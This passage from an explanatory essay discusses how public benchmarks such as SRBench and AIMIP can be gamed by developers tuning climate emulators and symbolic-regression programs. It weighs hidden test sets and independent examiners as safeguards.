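Once a test is public, developers can tune their models to pass it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues say this made fair comparisons on SRBench impossible after its data was released. Developers can also do this without intending to cheat, as when Mahesh and colleagues used the response to quadrupled carbon dioxide to choose among designs for their emulator.

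Ullrich and colleagues discuss the risk of "metric hacking", in which developers tune a model to score well on the tests. They argue that doing well on every test this way becomes nearly impossible if developers must report all the scores, and that a model tuned to pass well-designed tests will still be more consistent with physics.

The second reply is right only for some models. In the earlier S and C table, C is always twice S and the true law is y = S + C. If a published test raises S by 4 and leaves C unchanged, y should rise by 4. A developer who adds that case to the training data has cheated on the test, but if the model can only take the form y = aS + bC, the extra case forces a and b to their correct values, and the model learns the law. A large neural network is flexible enough to fit the extra case and still follow the old lookalike for other combinations of S and C.

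The first reply is stronger, but it depends on the tests covering different faults. Twenty scores that measure agreement with ERA5 can all improve even if the model's response to warmer seas does not.

Keeping the test secret is a more direct protection. The 2022 competition hid its datasets until all entries had been submitted. Kahlmeyer and colleagues reveal only overall scores, and they shuffle the problems, rows and input columns for each user to prevent users from working out the answers through repeated submissions. But the website doesn't receive the program, so they can't check whether a person helped find the formulas.

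### Who should run the tests

Developers currently run many of the tests used to evaluate their own models. Developers of PySR, Operon and ITEA helped write the new SRBench proposal, and ITEA was the only program that recovered a law. Martinek helped write TiSR, which scored highest in his comparison, at 69.4%. According to PCMDI's *AIMIP (PROTOTYPE)* page, AIMIP is led mainly by Ai2, which also builds ACE.

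None of this shows that the results are biased. AIMIP reported that Ai2's own model wrongly cooled the land, and developers often know best how to run their programs. But someone who helps build a model also influences which tests seem reasonable, which runs count as stable and which version to enter. An outside examiner could make those choices in advance and apply them to everyone. Ullrich and colleagues want such an examiner to check and collect the results, partly to stop groups from reporting only favorable scores.

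PCMDI is an obvious candidate to examine climate models, since it has the software and already evaluates models from other groups. Its page of AI results is still labelled a prototype, however, and it can't use the historical record as a hidden test because every developer already has ERA5. To test an emulator, an examiner could run the parent model under an unannounced forcing and keep the output secret until developers had submitted their entries. New weather can test a network trained on reanalysis, but only one year at a time and in a climate much like the one it was trained on.
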